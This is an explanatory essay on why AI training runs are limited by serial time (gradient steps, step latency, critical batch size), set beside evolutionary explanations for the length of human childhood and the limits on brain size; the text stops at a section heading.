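# Serial time limits on AI training runs and the length of human childhood

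## What does it mean for learning to take serial time?

A neural network learns through a long sequence of small corrections, each of which starts from the result of the one before. A developer with more computer chips can finish each correction sooner, but must still make the corrections in order. *Serial time* is the wall-clock time that such a sequence takes. Childhood also takes serial time. Twenty families cannot raise a child twenty times faster by dividing the work, because much of what a child learns at ten builds on what the child learned at nine. The largest training runs have lasted months, and human childhood lasts more than a decade. Whether learning time limits the size of brains or of trained models is a question partly for biologists and partly for engineers.

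### How a model learns

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next *token*, which is a word or a fragment of a word. *The Life of a Token* (2026) puts Dante's *Divine Comedy* at roughly 100,000 words and 125,000 tokens. The function's adjustable numbers are its *parameters*, and current models have billions of them. The *loss* is the model's average prediction error. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured it as most developers do, by cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text.

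Training lowers the loss in *gradient steps*. In each step the computer runs a batch of text through the model, compares the predictions with the real text, and works backwards to find how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss. That list of sensitivities, one per parameter, is the gradient. The computer then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. In its simplest form the rule is

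θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · g(θ(t), batch t)

where θ(t) stands for all the parameters after t steps, g is the gradient and η is a small number that sets how far the parameters move. The optimizers that developers use in practice also keep a running memory of earlier gradients, which leaves the dependence in place. The next gradient needs θ(t+1), and θ(t+1) does not exist until the current step has finished. A thousand machines that all compute gradients at θ(t) produce a more accurate version of one step. They do not produce a thousand steps.

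*Batch size* is the number of tokens of text used in one gradient step. GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, used a batch size of about 3.2 million tokens, which *The Life of a Token* equates to 26 copies of the *Divine Comedy*.

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Kaplan and colleagues estimate it from the number of parameters in the model, N, and the number of tokens of training text, D. For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four more, so the total is about 6ND. The estimate holds for dense models, which use every parameter on every token. For mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through only part of the network, N should count only the active parameters.

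The same compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of it. *Compute-optimal training* is the split that gives the lowest loss. *Revisiting the Shape Convention of Transformer Language Models* (2026) uses about 20 tokens per parameter at every scale, a ratio taken from Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 estimate. At that ratio, training a model with N parameters takes about 120N² operations, so a developer with a hundred times the compute should train a model ten times larger on ten times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues had estimated in 2020 that the optimal number of gradient steps grows only as the 0.03 power of compute, or about 15 per cent more steps for a hundredfold increase. If that had held, serial time would hardly have mattered. Under the later ratio, ten times the text means ten times the steps unless the batch grows as well.

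### The duration of a run

The length of a training run follows from an identity:

duration = (tokens / batch size) × time per step

The quotient in brackets is the number of gradient steps. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) is unusual in stating both the number of steps and the time per step. Its 3-billion-parameter model took 254,313 steps at about 0.56 seconds each, which gives the 40 hours that the paper reports.

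Most developers publish the figures needed to calculate the average time per training step, but not the result. *Neurograf v1* (October 2026), a report on a family of language models built mainly for Romanian, gives these figures for its largest model, which has 6 billion parameters. The model trained on 131 billion tokens, or 22 per parameter, which is close to the compute-optimal ratio. Training took 30.7 days at 2,097,152 tokens per step. Dividing total tokens by tokens per step gives about 62,500 steps, which matches the count in the report. Dividing 30.7 days, or about 2.65 million seconds, by 62,500 steps gives an average of 42 seconds per step, including any interruptions.

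Each step took a long time, 42 seconds, because under the report's settings each GPU (graphics processing unit, the usual kind of chip for training) handled only one sequence of 2,048 tokens at a time. It went through 256 sequences one after another and added up their gradients before the parameters were updated. Those 256 sequences make up a quarter of the batch, so the run must have used four GPUs. The training compute is consistent with this inference. About 4.7 × 10²¹ FLOP over 30.7 days on four GPUs is roughly 440 trillion operations per second per GPU, near the 415 trillion that *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports for its own GPUs.

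Those 256 sequences could have been processed at the same time, because they all used the same parameters. The developers worked through them in turn only because they had four GPUs. With 1,024 GPUs, each of the 1,024 sequences in the batch would have had its own chip, and each step would have taken about 0.17 seconds plus the time to combine the results. Training would still have taken 62,500 steps, but the computation would have taken roughly three hours instead of a month.

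### What extra chips leave untouched

Gene Amdahl, then a computer architect at IBM, made the general argument in 1967, and the formula that carries his name is short. Suppose a fraction s of a job's running time is serial, and the rest divides evenly over k times as many processors. The job then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

which stays below 1/s however large k becomes. If 5 per cent of a job is serial, no quantity of hardware makes it more than 20 times faster.

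Some of the work within a gradient step must also be done in order. In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) identify two serial dependencies in a training run, one between batches and one between layers. A network often has several dozen layers, and each takes the output of the layer below as its input. To divide the work among many chips, engineers can copy the model and give each copy a share of the batch, split the matrices inside a layer, place different layers on different chips, or spread out the experts of a mixture-of-experts model. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that these are the only ways to divide the matrix multiplications that make up most of the work. With all of them, a token must still pass through the ninth layer before it reaches the tenth.

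Splitting a batch among copies of the model also adds communication, because the copies have to combine their gradients before updating any parameters. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that with n copies, each must receive 2(n − 1)/n numbers per parameter per step, which is 1.5 for four copies and almost exactly 2 for a thousand. Adding copies therefore reduces the arithmetic each one does but slightly increases the data each one receives. Engineers can run part of this communication at the same time as computation, but only while there is enough computation left to overlap with it.

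*Step latency* is the shortest time one gradient step can take, however many chips are used. Suppose it is a tenth of a second for the Neurograf model. On four GPUs, each step takes 42 seconds, and latency accounts for a quarter of one per cent of that. On 1,024 GPUs, each step takes about 0.27 seconds, more than a third of which is latency, and the run lasts 4.6 hours. With unlimited GPUs, the run would still last 1.7 hours, because it has 62,500 steps and each would take a tenth of a second.

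In this simple picture the duration of a whole run splits into two terms:

duration ≈ training compute / (number of chips × useful speed of each) + number of steps × step latency

Batch size affects only the second term, through the number of steps. It cancels out of the first because a larger batch means fewer steps with proportionally more work in each. Adding chips shrinks the first term towards zero but doesn't change the second. The formula underestimates training time, since communication tends to get harder as a cluster grows, but it shows why there is a minimum.

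Published runs differ greatly in how they divide their time between the two factors of the identity, and two larger ones make a useful comparison. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model from the American start-up Arcee AI, trained on 17 trillion tokens. The batch held 12,288 sequences of 8,192 tokens for the first 4.9 trillion tokens and 16,384 sequences after that. Arcee's chief technology officer, Lucas Atkins, told VentureBeat that pre-training, the main stage of training on general text, took 33 days. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) covers a smaller mixture-of-experts model for programming, Laguna XS.2, which went from the start of training to public release in five weeks, so its pre-training took at most that long. In the table, an asterisk marks a value calculated from published figures.

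| Run | Active parameters | Tokens | Batch size (tokens) | Gradient steps | GPUs | Duration | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, 3B model | 3 billion | 500 billion | 2.0 million* | 254,313 | 160 | 40 hours | 0.56 |
| *Neurograf v1*, 6B model | 6 billion | 131 billion | 2.1 million | 62,500 | 4* | 30.7 days | 42* |
| Laguna XS.2 (Poolside) | 3 billion | over 30 trillion | 24 million | at least about 1.2 million* | 2,048 | under 5 weeks | at most about 2.5* |
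| Trinity Large (Sirovatka and colleagues) | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 101 million, then 134 million | about 138,800* | 2,048 | 33 days | 20.5* |

The first two rows have nearly the same batch size, so comparing them shows how well the work divides across GPUs at small scale. The 3-billion-parameter run had 40 times as many GPUs and a model half as large, so perfect division would make its steps about 80 times shorter, and they were about 76 times shorter. Some of that agreement may be luck, since the two groups may not have used the same type of GPU.

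The two larger runs used the same number of chips for about the same number of weeks, yet Laguna XS.2 took some nine times as many steps. A cluster of that size can clearly complete a step in less than Trinity's 20 seconds, although Laguna had about a quarter of the active parameters and a batch roughly a fifth as large. Trinity's batch of 16,384 sequences was divided over 2,048 GPUs, so each GPU processed eight sequences per step, and Arcee could in principle have shortened the steps by spreading the batch over eight times as many chips. Faster chips also shorten a step. Atkins estimated that the same pre-training would have taken two to three months on Nvidia's previous generation of hardware, which works out to 37 to 56 seconds per step for the same number of steps.

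A developer with spare chips can also enlarge the batch and take fewer steps. Arcee did this with Trinity Nano, a small sibling of Trinity Large. When Sirovatka and colleagues moved it from 256 to 512 GPUs, they doubled the batch from 4,096 to 8,192 sequences to make better use of the hardware. But beyond what researchers call the *critical batch size*, the model learns less from each token, and the reduction in steps from adding more data to each one shrinks rapidly. A developer therefore can't remove the serial limit by putting the whole training text into a single step. The minimum duration of a run depends on how many steps the model needs at the largest useful batch and how short each step can be, and buying more chips cannot directly change either.

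### The comparison with childhood

Humans have a long *juvenile period*, the time from birth to reproductive maturity. People compare it with training runs when they debate how fast AI could advance. If slow learning held back the evolution of large brains, because a larger brain took too many years to become useful, then it might also hold back large models, even for a developer with all the chips it wanted. That inference depends on the disputed biological claim that children take so long to mature because they have so much to learn.

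## Why is human childhood so long, and did it limit brain size?

Humans mature later than chimpanzees, but the gap is smaller than descriptions of an exceptionally long human childhood suggest. *A Theory of Human Life History Evolution* (Kaplan, Hill and colleagues, 2000) compared wild chimpanzees with hunter-gatherers who lived almost entirely on wild foods. Women in the foraging groups had their first child at an average age of 19.7, compared with 14.3 for female chimpanzees. The two species differ much more in the length of adult life.

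| | Hunter-gatherers | Wild chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| Weaning | about 2.5 years | about 5 years |
| Weight gain between ages 5 and 10 | 2.1 kg a year | 2.5 kg a year |
| Young begin to feed themselves fully | mid- to late teens | soon after weaning |
| Survival to age 15 | 60% | 35% |
| First birth | 19.7 years | 14.3 years |
| Interval between births, if the first child survives | 41 months | 67 months |
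| Further life expectancy at age 15 | 39 years | 15 years |

The chimpanzee survival figures may be too low, because the records include deaths from epidemics. First birth also comes some time after puberty. *Emerging Adulthood, a Pre-adult Life-History Stage* reports that among the !Kung of the Kalahari, girls first menstruated at 16.6 on average and first gave birth at 19.

The brain reaches its full size much earlier, at around age six according to *Trajectories of Brain Lactate and Re-visited Oxygen-Glucose Index Calculations*. The density of synapses, the connections between nerve cells, peaks at two to three years and then falls as the brain prunes them. Myelination, the growth of the fatty insulation that speeds up nerve signals, stays rapid until about age ten. Anatomists who compared humans and chimpanzees in 2012 found that the chimpanzee cortex has its adult level of myelin by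 about sexual maturity, whereas the human cortex is still adding myelin after adolescence.

Skill at getting food comes later still. In *The life history of human foraging*, Koster, McElreath and colleagues (2020) estimated that the average hunter's skill peaks at 33. Young chimpanzees need several years to learn to fish for termites as well as adults do, but after weaning they find roughly as much food as they eat. A human forager's brain reaches full size at six, but the forager has a first child at about twenty and hunts best in their thirties. Explanations for late maturity differ over which of these processes, if any, delays the others.

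### Three explanations

Eric Charnov, an evolutionary biologist, worked out when an animal should stop growing and start to breed. His model leaves learning out altogether. An animal that grows for another year becomes a larger adult and can gather more energy for its offspring. It also runs another year's risk of dying before it has any. If μ is the yearly death rate and P(t) is the energy that an adult can put into reproduction after maturing at age t, lifetime reproduction is proportional to

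e^(−μt) · P(t) / μ

and it is highest when

P′(t) / P(t) = μ

The left side is the proportional gain in adult output from waiting a little longer, and the right side is the proportional loss from deaths in the meantime. If 4 per cent of animals die each year, waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of growth adds more than 4 per cent to adult output. The proportional gain shrinks as animals grow, so the two sides eventually become equal, and this happens later when the death rate is lower.

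How much later depends on how animals grow. Kaplan and colleagues give the usual law for mammals as dw/dt = A·w^0.75, where w is body weight and A is a growth constant. Suppose that a mature animal puts into offspring the energy that it previously put into growth, so that P is proportional to w^0.75 as well. Solving the condition then gives

time from weaning to maturity = (3/μ) · (1 − δ^0.25)

where δ is weight at weaning as a fraction of adult weight. If δ is a third, the answer is about 0.72/μ. The growth constant has cancelled out, which means that an animal that grows slowly throughout its youth should end up smaller, but should not mature later.

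The figures in the table allow a rough check if μ is taken as one divided by the further life expectancy at 15. The formula then gives about 11 years from weaning to maturity for chimpanzees and about 28 for human foragers. The observed intervals to first birth are about 9 and 17 years. On this calculation, low adult mortality is enough to produce a childhood even longer than the human one. The model is crude because it assumes a constant death rate and young that feed themselves from weaning onwards, which human children don't do. Still, the length of childhood alone is not evidence that children need the time to learn.

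The anthropologist Kristen Hawkes and her co-workers built on Charnov's result to explain why adult mortality fell. Their grandmother hypothesis holds that women past childbearing gathered food for their grandchildren, which let their daughters wean early and conceive again. Women who stayed vigorous into old age therefore left more descendants, and selection lengthened the lifespan. Lower adult mortality made it safer to mature late, so childhood grew longer. Under this hypothesis, children use the extra years to learn, but the need to learn is not why childhood lengthened.

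Kaplan and colleagues keep Charnov's condition but make P depend on *embodied capital* instead of body size. Embodied capital covers strength, coordination, knowledge, skill and social ties. Chimpanzees eat mostly foods that are easy to collect, while human foragers specialise in rich foods that are hard to get, such as game animals, deeply buried roots and nuts in hard shells. If adult output depends on skills that take years to acquire, P keeps rising steeply for longer and the best age at maturity is later.

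In their model, energy spent on staying alive can also lower the death rate, and output can keep growing after maturity, at a rate g, as adults learn on the job. With this growth, the 1/μ in the formula for lifetime reproduction becomes 1/(μ − g). If the death rate is 3 per cent and output grows by 1 per cent a year, a mature forager can expect the equivalent of 50 years of starting output instead of 33. That raises the return on energy spent staying alive, and the resulting lower death rate favours a longer childhood. But g does not appear in the condition for the age at maturity, so in this model adult learning can lengthen childhood only by lowering the death rate.

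Kaplan and Robson (2002), in *The emergence of humans*, describe the large brain as an investment that uses resources early and brings rewards later. In Kaplan and colleagues' foraging data, children had by age 15 eaten more than a quarter of the food they could expect to eat in their lives, but had acquired less than 5 per cent of what they would ever acquire. This pattern fits the learning explanation, but it would look much the same if children were simply too small and weak to do the work.

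The remaining explanation concerns energy. In *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues (2014) used existing PET and MRI scans to calculate how much glucose the brain consumes from birth to adulthood. They found that consumption peaks in childhood, at a rate equal to 66 per cent of the body's resting metabolism, or 43 per cent of its daily energy requirement. PsyPost, a psychology news site, puts the peak at age five. Earlier estimates put it at birth. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* cites estimates of 87 per cent of resting metabolism for newborns and 44 per cent at age five. The revision matters because it moves the peak to the years when the body grows most slowly. Kuzawa and colleagues report that from infancy to puberty, body growth slows as the brain's demand rises and speeds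 up as that demand falls.

Kaplan and colleagues' weights for forager children give a growth constant A of only about 0.2 between the ages of five and ten, compared with 0.4 in the average primate and about 1 in most mammals. Those children take five years to grow from 15.7 to 24.9 kg, which would take about two and a half years at the average primate rate. Under Charnov's condition, a temporary slowdown postpones maturity by the time lost, unlike a growth rate that is low throughout, because the animal reaches its best adult weight that much later. Energy could therefore account for two or three of the five and a half years by which human first births lag behind those of chimpanzees. This is an upper estimate for these years of childhood, because it attributes the whole slowdown to the brain. Two curves that mirror each other don't prove that one causes the other, and the brain's demand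 is already falling a decade before foragers have their first child.

The explanations are compatible, and all may be partly right. The sharpest disagreement is between the learning explanation and the grandmother hypothesis. Gurven, Kaplan and Gutierrez (2006), in *How long does it take to become a proficient hunter?*, reduce it to whether foraging success depends on body size alone or also on a long period of learning, which fieldwork can address.

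### Strength and practice

If practice matters, people who have had less of it should do worse. In a study published in 2002, two anthropologists tested this among the Hadza, foragers in northern Tanzania. They paid people to dig for tubers, shoot arrows at targets and climb baobab trees, a dangerous skill that the Hadza use to reach honey. Women spend far more time digging than men, yet men dug just as efficiently. Children who had spent years at boarding school instead of in the bush did no worse at digging or archery than children who had never left. Among those willing to climb, ability did not change with age.

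These results count against a simple version of the learning explanation. They also fit what Hawkes and Blurton Jones observed of everyday Hadza foraging, where young children gather energetically but lack the strength to dig up the deeply buried tubers that are the year-round staple. But the experimenters acknowledged that a few lost years might badly affect some skill they did not test. Gurven and colleagues add that most experiments have studied the easiest parts of foraging. They also count Hadza tuber digging among the tasks where skill has a large effect, while the experimenters concluded the opposite.

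Gurven and colleagues studied the separate skills involved in hunting among the Tsimane, who farm, fish and hunt in lowland Bolivia. From October 2002 to July 2003, an interviewer asked 59 men in two villages every other day about their hunting. The sample covered 420 trips and 654 kills. None of the men had been to school, so differences in schooling could not explain the older hunters' advantage. The researchers also measured strength, held archery contests with a plantain heart as the target, and asked 42 men and boys to identify animal tracks drawn on cards.

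| Ability | Age at peak | What went with improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Total body strength | 29 | physical growth |
| Noticing tracks, sounds, smells and droppings | mid-20s | mostly body size and strength |
| Hitting a fixed target with an arrow | follows growth in body weight | weight |
| Identifying tracks on cards | 35 to 40 | age and strength about equally |
| Encountering the animals themselves | 37 | age more than strength |
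| Killing an animal | 39 | age and body size |
| Calories gained per hour | 45 | age and body size |

Hunting skills peak in the order that Gurven and colleagues had predicted. Those that depend on a grown body peak first, and those that depend on judgement about where an animal is and how to approach it peak ten to twenty years after a man is fully grown. Marksmanship matters less than getting into position for a shot. Motivation doesn't explain much of this pattern, at least once an animal is in view, because hunters of all ages pursued almost nine in ten of the animals they met.

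The share of the improvement that comes from practice is less certain than the ordering. The researchers had no direct measure of learning, so they counted as skill whatever age predicted after allowing for body size. Between ages 10 and 40, age accounted for 78 per cent of the rise in encounters with prey when compared with strength, but only 17 per cent when compared with weight. It accounted for about half of the rise in calories per hour when compared with height or weight. Boys get older and heavier at the same time, and neither effect was statistically significant when the model included both. In the comparison with strength, Gurven and colleagues call the effect of age on calories highly significant, but their table gives p-values of 0.12 and 0.07 for the age term. The data show that hunters keep improving after their bodies have stopped growing, but not precisely how much childhood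 contributes.

A deeper difficulty for the learning explanation is that most Tsimane men raise children while they are still learning to hunt. They marry at about 22 and peak as hunters some twenty years later. If men can keep learning after they become fathers, the need to learn is no reason to delay fatherhood. The explanation works only if some of the skill is much harder to acquire after maturity. Gurven and colleagues offer two observations that support this. Tsimane men who grew up in towns and took up hunting later rarely caught up with those who grew up hunting. And when researchers paid young Ache men in Paraguay for every animal they killed over thirteen months, the men hunted far more but brought back no more per hour. The second result could also mean that practice does little to improve hunting.

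Koster and colleagues assembled a much larger dataset of about 23,000 hunting records from more than 1,800 people at 40 sites. They used a statistical model to separate a hunter's skill from the effects of labour and equipment. The average hunter is most skilled at 33, but he already has 89 per cent of that skill at 18 and does not drop below that level until after 56. At 80 he may still have two-thirds of his peak skill. The average age of peak skill ranges from 24 among the Matsigenka of Peru to 45 among the Valley Bisa of Zambia.

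The rise in hunting skill from 89 to 100 per cent between ages 18 and 33 is a gain of about 0.8 per cent a year, while a death rate of one in 39 is about 2.6 per cent a year. Under Charnov's condition, the risk of dying while waiting to mature past 18 therefore outweighs the gain in skill. This is consistent with foragers maturing in their late teens, and it places the relevant learning in adolescence or earlier, rather than in the long climb to mastery that the Tsimane study documented. The calculation is only approximate, because skill is not quite the same as food brought home. It also doesn't favour learning over growth, because Koster and colleagues had the hunters' ages but not their strength.

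The sample provides limited evidence about childhood for two reasons. The Ache alone account for 14,364 of the records. *Foraging complexity and the evolution of childhood* (2022) also notes that only 7 per cent of the observations come from people under 20 and 0.2 per cent from children under ten, which is fewer than fifty records. Much of the early part of the curve is therefore inferred from the shape of the model.

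Later studies tend to put competence at younger ages. *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children*, a 2026 simulation study, treats the findings of Koster and colleagues as a reason to modify the embodied capital model. It also cites research on a wide range of Tsimane skills, which found that people had acquired most of them by age 20. *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?*, a review of ethnographic accounts, finds that children can make simple tools, gather plants and hunt small animals by late childhood. But they learn to hunt big game, make tools with several components and gain detailed ecological knowledge only at the end of childhood or in adulthood.

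The studies agree fairly well once tasks are sorted by whether they demand strength, knowledge, or both. Digging, climbing and shooting at a fixed target depend mostly on the body. On the reefs of the Torres Strait, Meriam children's fishing and hunting returns rise as they grow. Finding mobile prey and closing in on it take experience, and cracking mongongo nuts in the Okavango Delta also rewards skill. Cross-cultural comparisons also suggest that experience matters in hunting. Gurven and colleagues report that 40-year-olds bring back about twice as much per hour as 20-year-olds among the Tsimane, who often hunt with dogs and shotguns, and about four times as much among the Ache, who rely more on traditional methods.

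Most of this evidence is about men, but the timetable uses women's age at first birth as the age at maturity. Kaplan and colleagues found that the food returns of Hiwi women in Venezuela and of Hadza women keep rising past mid-adulthood. But nobody has shown, with strength measured separately, that a woman who started having children at 15 would lose enough skill to offset the four or five years she gained.

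Theoretical work shows only that learning could be a sufficient explanation. *A model for brain life history evolution* (2017) calculates how an individual should divide energy between brain, body and reproduction when the only challenge is to extract food from the environment. When success depends steeply on skill, the model produces life stages and a brain and body of ancient human size, even without social competition. Koster and colleagues describe a successor model in which the brain grows before the body, because that order leaves more time to learn. Such models assume the steep dependence on skill that the field studies are trying to measure.

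### How slow development could cap brain size

Species with larger brains tend to mature later. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel reported in 2019 that age at sexual maturity in birds and mammals correlates more closely with the number of neurons in the cortex than with body mass. Humans mature at about the age predicted by their very large number of cortical neurons. This correlation alone does not show that more neurons take longer to train.

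The correlation between brain size and slow development doesn't show that large-brained species mature late because they have more to learn. Isler and van Schaik point out in *How Humans Evolved Large Brains*, a 2014 review of the comparative evidence, that lifespan, age at maturity, birth intervals and brain size all vary together. When researchers put such variables into one regression, the one measured most accurately tends to explain the most variation, whether or not it is the cause. Large-brained species might develop slowly because they live longer. If a clever animal survives better, Charnov's condition implies that it will mature later even if it has nothing more to learn. The energy needs of neurons could also delay maturity. Both explanations predict the same correlation as the learning explanation does.

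Whatever its cause, slow development can still limit brain size. Isler and van Schaik start from how much energy the brain needs. An adult human uses 20 to 25 per cent of resting metabolism on the brain, and a newborn more than 60 per cent. The brain can't shut down when food is scarce without risking permanent damage. A species with a larger brain must therefore take in more energy or use less elsewhere, and growth and reproduction are among the largest uses of energy. A mother who must supply energy to a larger-brained infant has fewer offspring, further apart, and the young grow more slowly.

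Experiments support the trade-off in small animals. Female guppies bred for large brains had fewer offspring than those from smaller-brained lines. In fruit flies, learning itself reduced later fertility. Isler and van Schaik caution that results from small, fast-breeding animals may not apply to large, long-lived ones, where nobody can run the experiment.

At some point the delays become fatal to the species. A population holds steady only if the average newborn female leaves at least one daughter, which requires

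½ × (chance of surviving to maturity) × (births per mature female) ≥ 1

A larger brain lowers this product in two ways. Females mature later, so more of them die before they breed, and the intervals between births are longer, so they have fewer offspring. *How Our Ancestors Broke through the Gray Ceiling* (Isler and van Schaik, 2012) uses *gray ceiling* to mean the brain size beyond which such a population can no longer replace itself and so dies out, even if its members are cleverer.

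Kaplan and colleagues' figures show that a population with chimpanzees' survival and birth rates could not sustain itself if it matured as late as humans do. A forager woman who has her first child at 19.7, her last at 39.0 and the others 41 months apart has between six and seven births. If 60 per cent of her children survive to 15, she has about two surviving daughters. With births 67 months apart, like a chimpanzee's, she would have about 1.3. If her children also survived no better than young chimpanzees, she would have 0.8, and the population would shrink. The arithmetic is rough, because it assumes that every woman who reaches maturity lives to 39 and that losing an infant does not bring the next birth forward. Chimpanzees themselves have little room to mature later, since the records in Kaplan and colleagues' sample already imply slightly negative population growth, though habitat loss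 and disease may be partly to blame.

The ceiling differs between species. A larger brain can help an animal find food and avoid predators, and the lives it saves make up for some of the lost births. Small animals gain less because predators kill many of them however clever they are. A richer diet also helps. Isler and van Schaik found that differences in basal metabolic rate, the energy a body uses at rest, account for up to 35 per cent of the variation in relative brain size among primates, although they can't say which causes the other. Their group found no general trade-off between brain and gut size in a sample of 100 mammal species, contrary to the popular hypothesis that brains grew as guts shrank, though the hypothesis may still apply to humans.

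Help with raising the young changes both terms of the replacement condition. When others bring food, a mother can wean her infant early and conceive again while the older child is still dependent. Human mothers have children closer together than chimpanzee mothers do, even though human children take longer to grow up. Provisioning also lets children grow slowly without having to find food in dangerous places, so more of them survive. *Looking for unity in diversity* (Burkart, van Schaik and Griesser, 2017) lists features of human childcare that are unusual among animals, including helpers past reproductive age, extensive sharing of food among adults and a division of labour between the sexes.

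Researchers disagree about who the main helpers were. In Kaplan and colleagues' data, men produce most of the surplus. They supply 84 per cent of the calories that Ache adults bring in, though among the !Kung and the Gwi of southern Africa women supply more than half. Hawkes and Blurton Jones emphasise older Hadza women, who spend more time gathering tubers than women of childbearing age and collect them about as fast as younger adults. The gray ceiling argument is compatible with either kind of help, since it requires only food that the mother did not have to find herself.

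The order of events is harder to establish. *How Our Ancestors Broke through the Gray Ceiling* places cooperative breeding, the shared care of young, in early *Homo*. *Cooperative breeding as a likely early catalyst of human evolution*, a preprint, also argues for an early date and suggests that shared care may have triggered the larger brains and slower maturation that followed. In the fossil record, brain size and the length of development seem to increase together. Gurven and colleagues note that early *Homo ergaster* already shows both increases, though both are much smaller than in modern humans. Fossils are good evidence of brain size but reveal almost nothing about childcare, so the argument that shared care was the cause rests on comparisons between living species.

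According to *From fossils to mind*, average brain volume in *Homo* rose from about 600 cubic centimetres in *Homo habilis* to 1,350 in people today. If slow development once kept brains near the size of an ape's, early humans got past that limit while their childhoods were becoming longer. The modern forager populations for which Kaplan and colleagues had life tables were all growing, which they would not be if their children took as long to raise as the population could sustain. Harsher conditions in the past may have left less room for a longer childhood. But those life tables give no evidence that the time needed to raise a child keeps human brains from being larger now.

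## How many examples can one gradient step usefully absorb?

The minimum duration of a training run depends on its number of gradient steps, and for a given amount of text, a developer can reduce that number only by enlarging the batch. Doubling a small batch nearly halves the number of steps needed to reach the same performance, but doubling a very large one hardly reduces it. Each step uses a batch to estimate the direction in which to adjust the model's weights, and more examples barely improve an estimate that is already good.

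### Averaging out the noise

Each example in a batch has its own gradient. A page about chess and a page about tax law pull the parameters in different directions, although both pull towards better English. The true gradient, G, is the direction that would lower the average loss over all text, and the average of the gradients in a batch is an estimate of it. If the examples are independent, averaging the gradients of B examples divides the variance of the estimate by B, so using four times as many examples halves the typical error.

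With a small batch, the error in the estimate is much larger than G, so most of each step is random movement. Ten such steps achieve little more than one step with a batch ten times larger, and merging them saves nine steps with almost no extra data. With a very large batch, the estimate is already almost equal to G, so doubling the batch doubles the computation but barely changes the step.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this reasoning into a formula. They calculated how far one step lowers the loss if the developer chooses the best *learning rate*, the usual name for η in the update rule. For small movements, the expected fall in the loss is approximately

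η|G|² − ½η² (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

where H, the Hessian, describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move, and Σ is the covariance of the gradients of single examples. The first term is the progress from moving downhill. The second is the penalty for overshooting, which comes partly from the curvature of the loss and partly from noise, and only the noise part shrinks as the batch grows. The expression is largest when η = |G|² / (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B). Putting that value back in gives

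gain per step = maximum gain / (1 + B_noise/B), with B_noise = tr(HΣ) / GᵀHG

B_noise is the *gradient noise scale*. If the loss has the same curvature in every direction, it reduces to tr(Σ)/|G|², the total variance of single-example gradients divided by the squared length of the true gradient. Researchers usually measure this simplified version because calculating the Hessian of a large model takes too much compute.

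The step from one update to a whole run is easiest to see if the noise scale stays constant. Let Smin be the number of steps the run would need at the maximum gain. With batch size B it needs

S = Smin (1 + B_noise/B)

steps and processes

E = B × S = Smin (B + B_noise)

examples. As the batch becomes very small, E approaches its minimum, Emin = Smin × B_noise. So S/Smin − 1 equals B_noise/B, E/Emin − 1 equals B/B_noise, and multiplying the two gives

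(S/Smin − 1)(E/Emin − 1) = 1

McCandlish and his co-authors define the critical batch size as Emin/Smin, which equals the noise scale in this simplified derivation. The noise scale changes during a real run, but they reach the same equation by averaging over the steps. The next table applies the equation to three batch sizes.

| Batch size | Gain per step | Steps needed | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
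| one tenth of critical | 9% of maximum | 11 × minimum | 1.1 × minimum |
| critical | 50% of maximum | 2 × minimum | 2 × minimum |
| ten times critical | 91% of maximum | 1.1 × minimum | 11 × minimum |

Going from the first row to the second cuts the number of steps by a factor of 5.5 and needs 82 per cent more data. Moving to the third row needs 5.5 times as much data again and saves less than half of the remaining steps. Past the critical batch size, adding chips can at most halve the number of steps. The two-term formula for the duration of a run treated training compute as fixed. That is reasonable only well below the critical batch size, because above it the run needs more text, and therefore more compute, to reach the same loss.

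### Measuring the limit

McCandlish and colleagues tested the equation on image classification, image generation, language modelling and video games. For each task they trained models at a range of batch sizes, tuned the learning rate for each size, and recorded how many steps and examples the model needed to reach various performance targets. The hyperbola fitted the results well in most cases. They then compared the fitted critical batch sizes with the simplified noise scale, which they could measure in a single run.

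| Task and unit | Critical batch size, early in training | Critical batch size, whole run | Noise scale, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (images) | 20 | 200 | 900 |
| ImageNet photographs (images) | 1,000 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Compressing house-number photographs (images) | 10 | 40 | 2 |
| Billion Word text (tokens) | 700 | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Dota 2, one against one (frames) | 50,000 | 3,000,000 | 300,000 |

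The noise scale tracks the critical batch size across a very wide range, but it is only a rough guide to any single task. It is about five times too high for the digits, ten times too low for Dota and twenty times too low for the compression task. It also depends on the training settings. When the researchers cut the ratio of learning rate to batch size by a factor of 16 partway through a run, the noise scale rose by the same factor.

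In every row, the critical batch size grows during training. Early on, the model can learn the same things from almost any text, such as which words are common, so a few examples are enough to estimate the direction of the gradient. Once it has learned these things, the true gradient shrinks while the variation between examples stays about the same, so estimating the direction takes more examples. The same reasoning suggests that harder tasks should tolerate larger batches. McCandlish and his co-authors note that the noise scale for Dota was about a thousand times that for simple Atari games, but the number of training steps needed did not increase by nearly as much. They took this as a hint that much of the extra compute for more powerful models could run in parallel.

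Shallue and colleagues measured the same relation between batch size and steps in a 2018 study of different architectures and data sets. In 2020 *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* modeled the critical batch size of language models as a function of the loss alone. A developer can lower the loss with a bigger model or more text, and this rule cannot show whether both raise the critical batch size equally.

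### More data raises the limit, a bigger model hardly does

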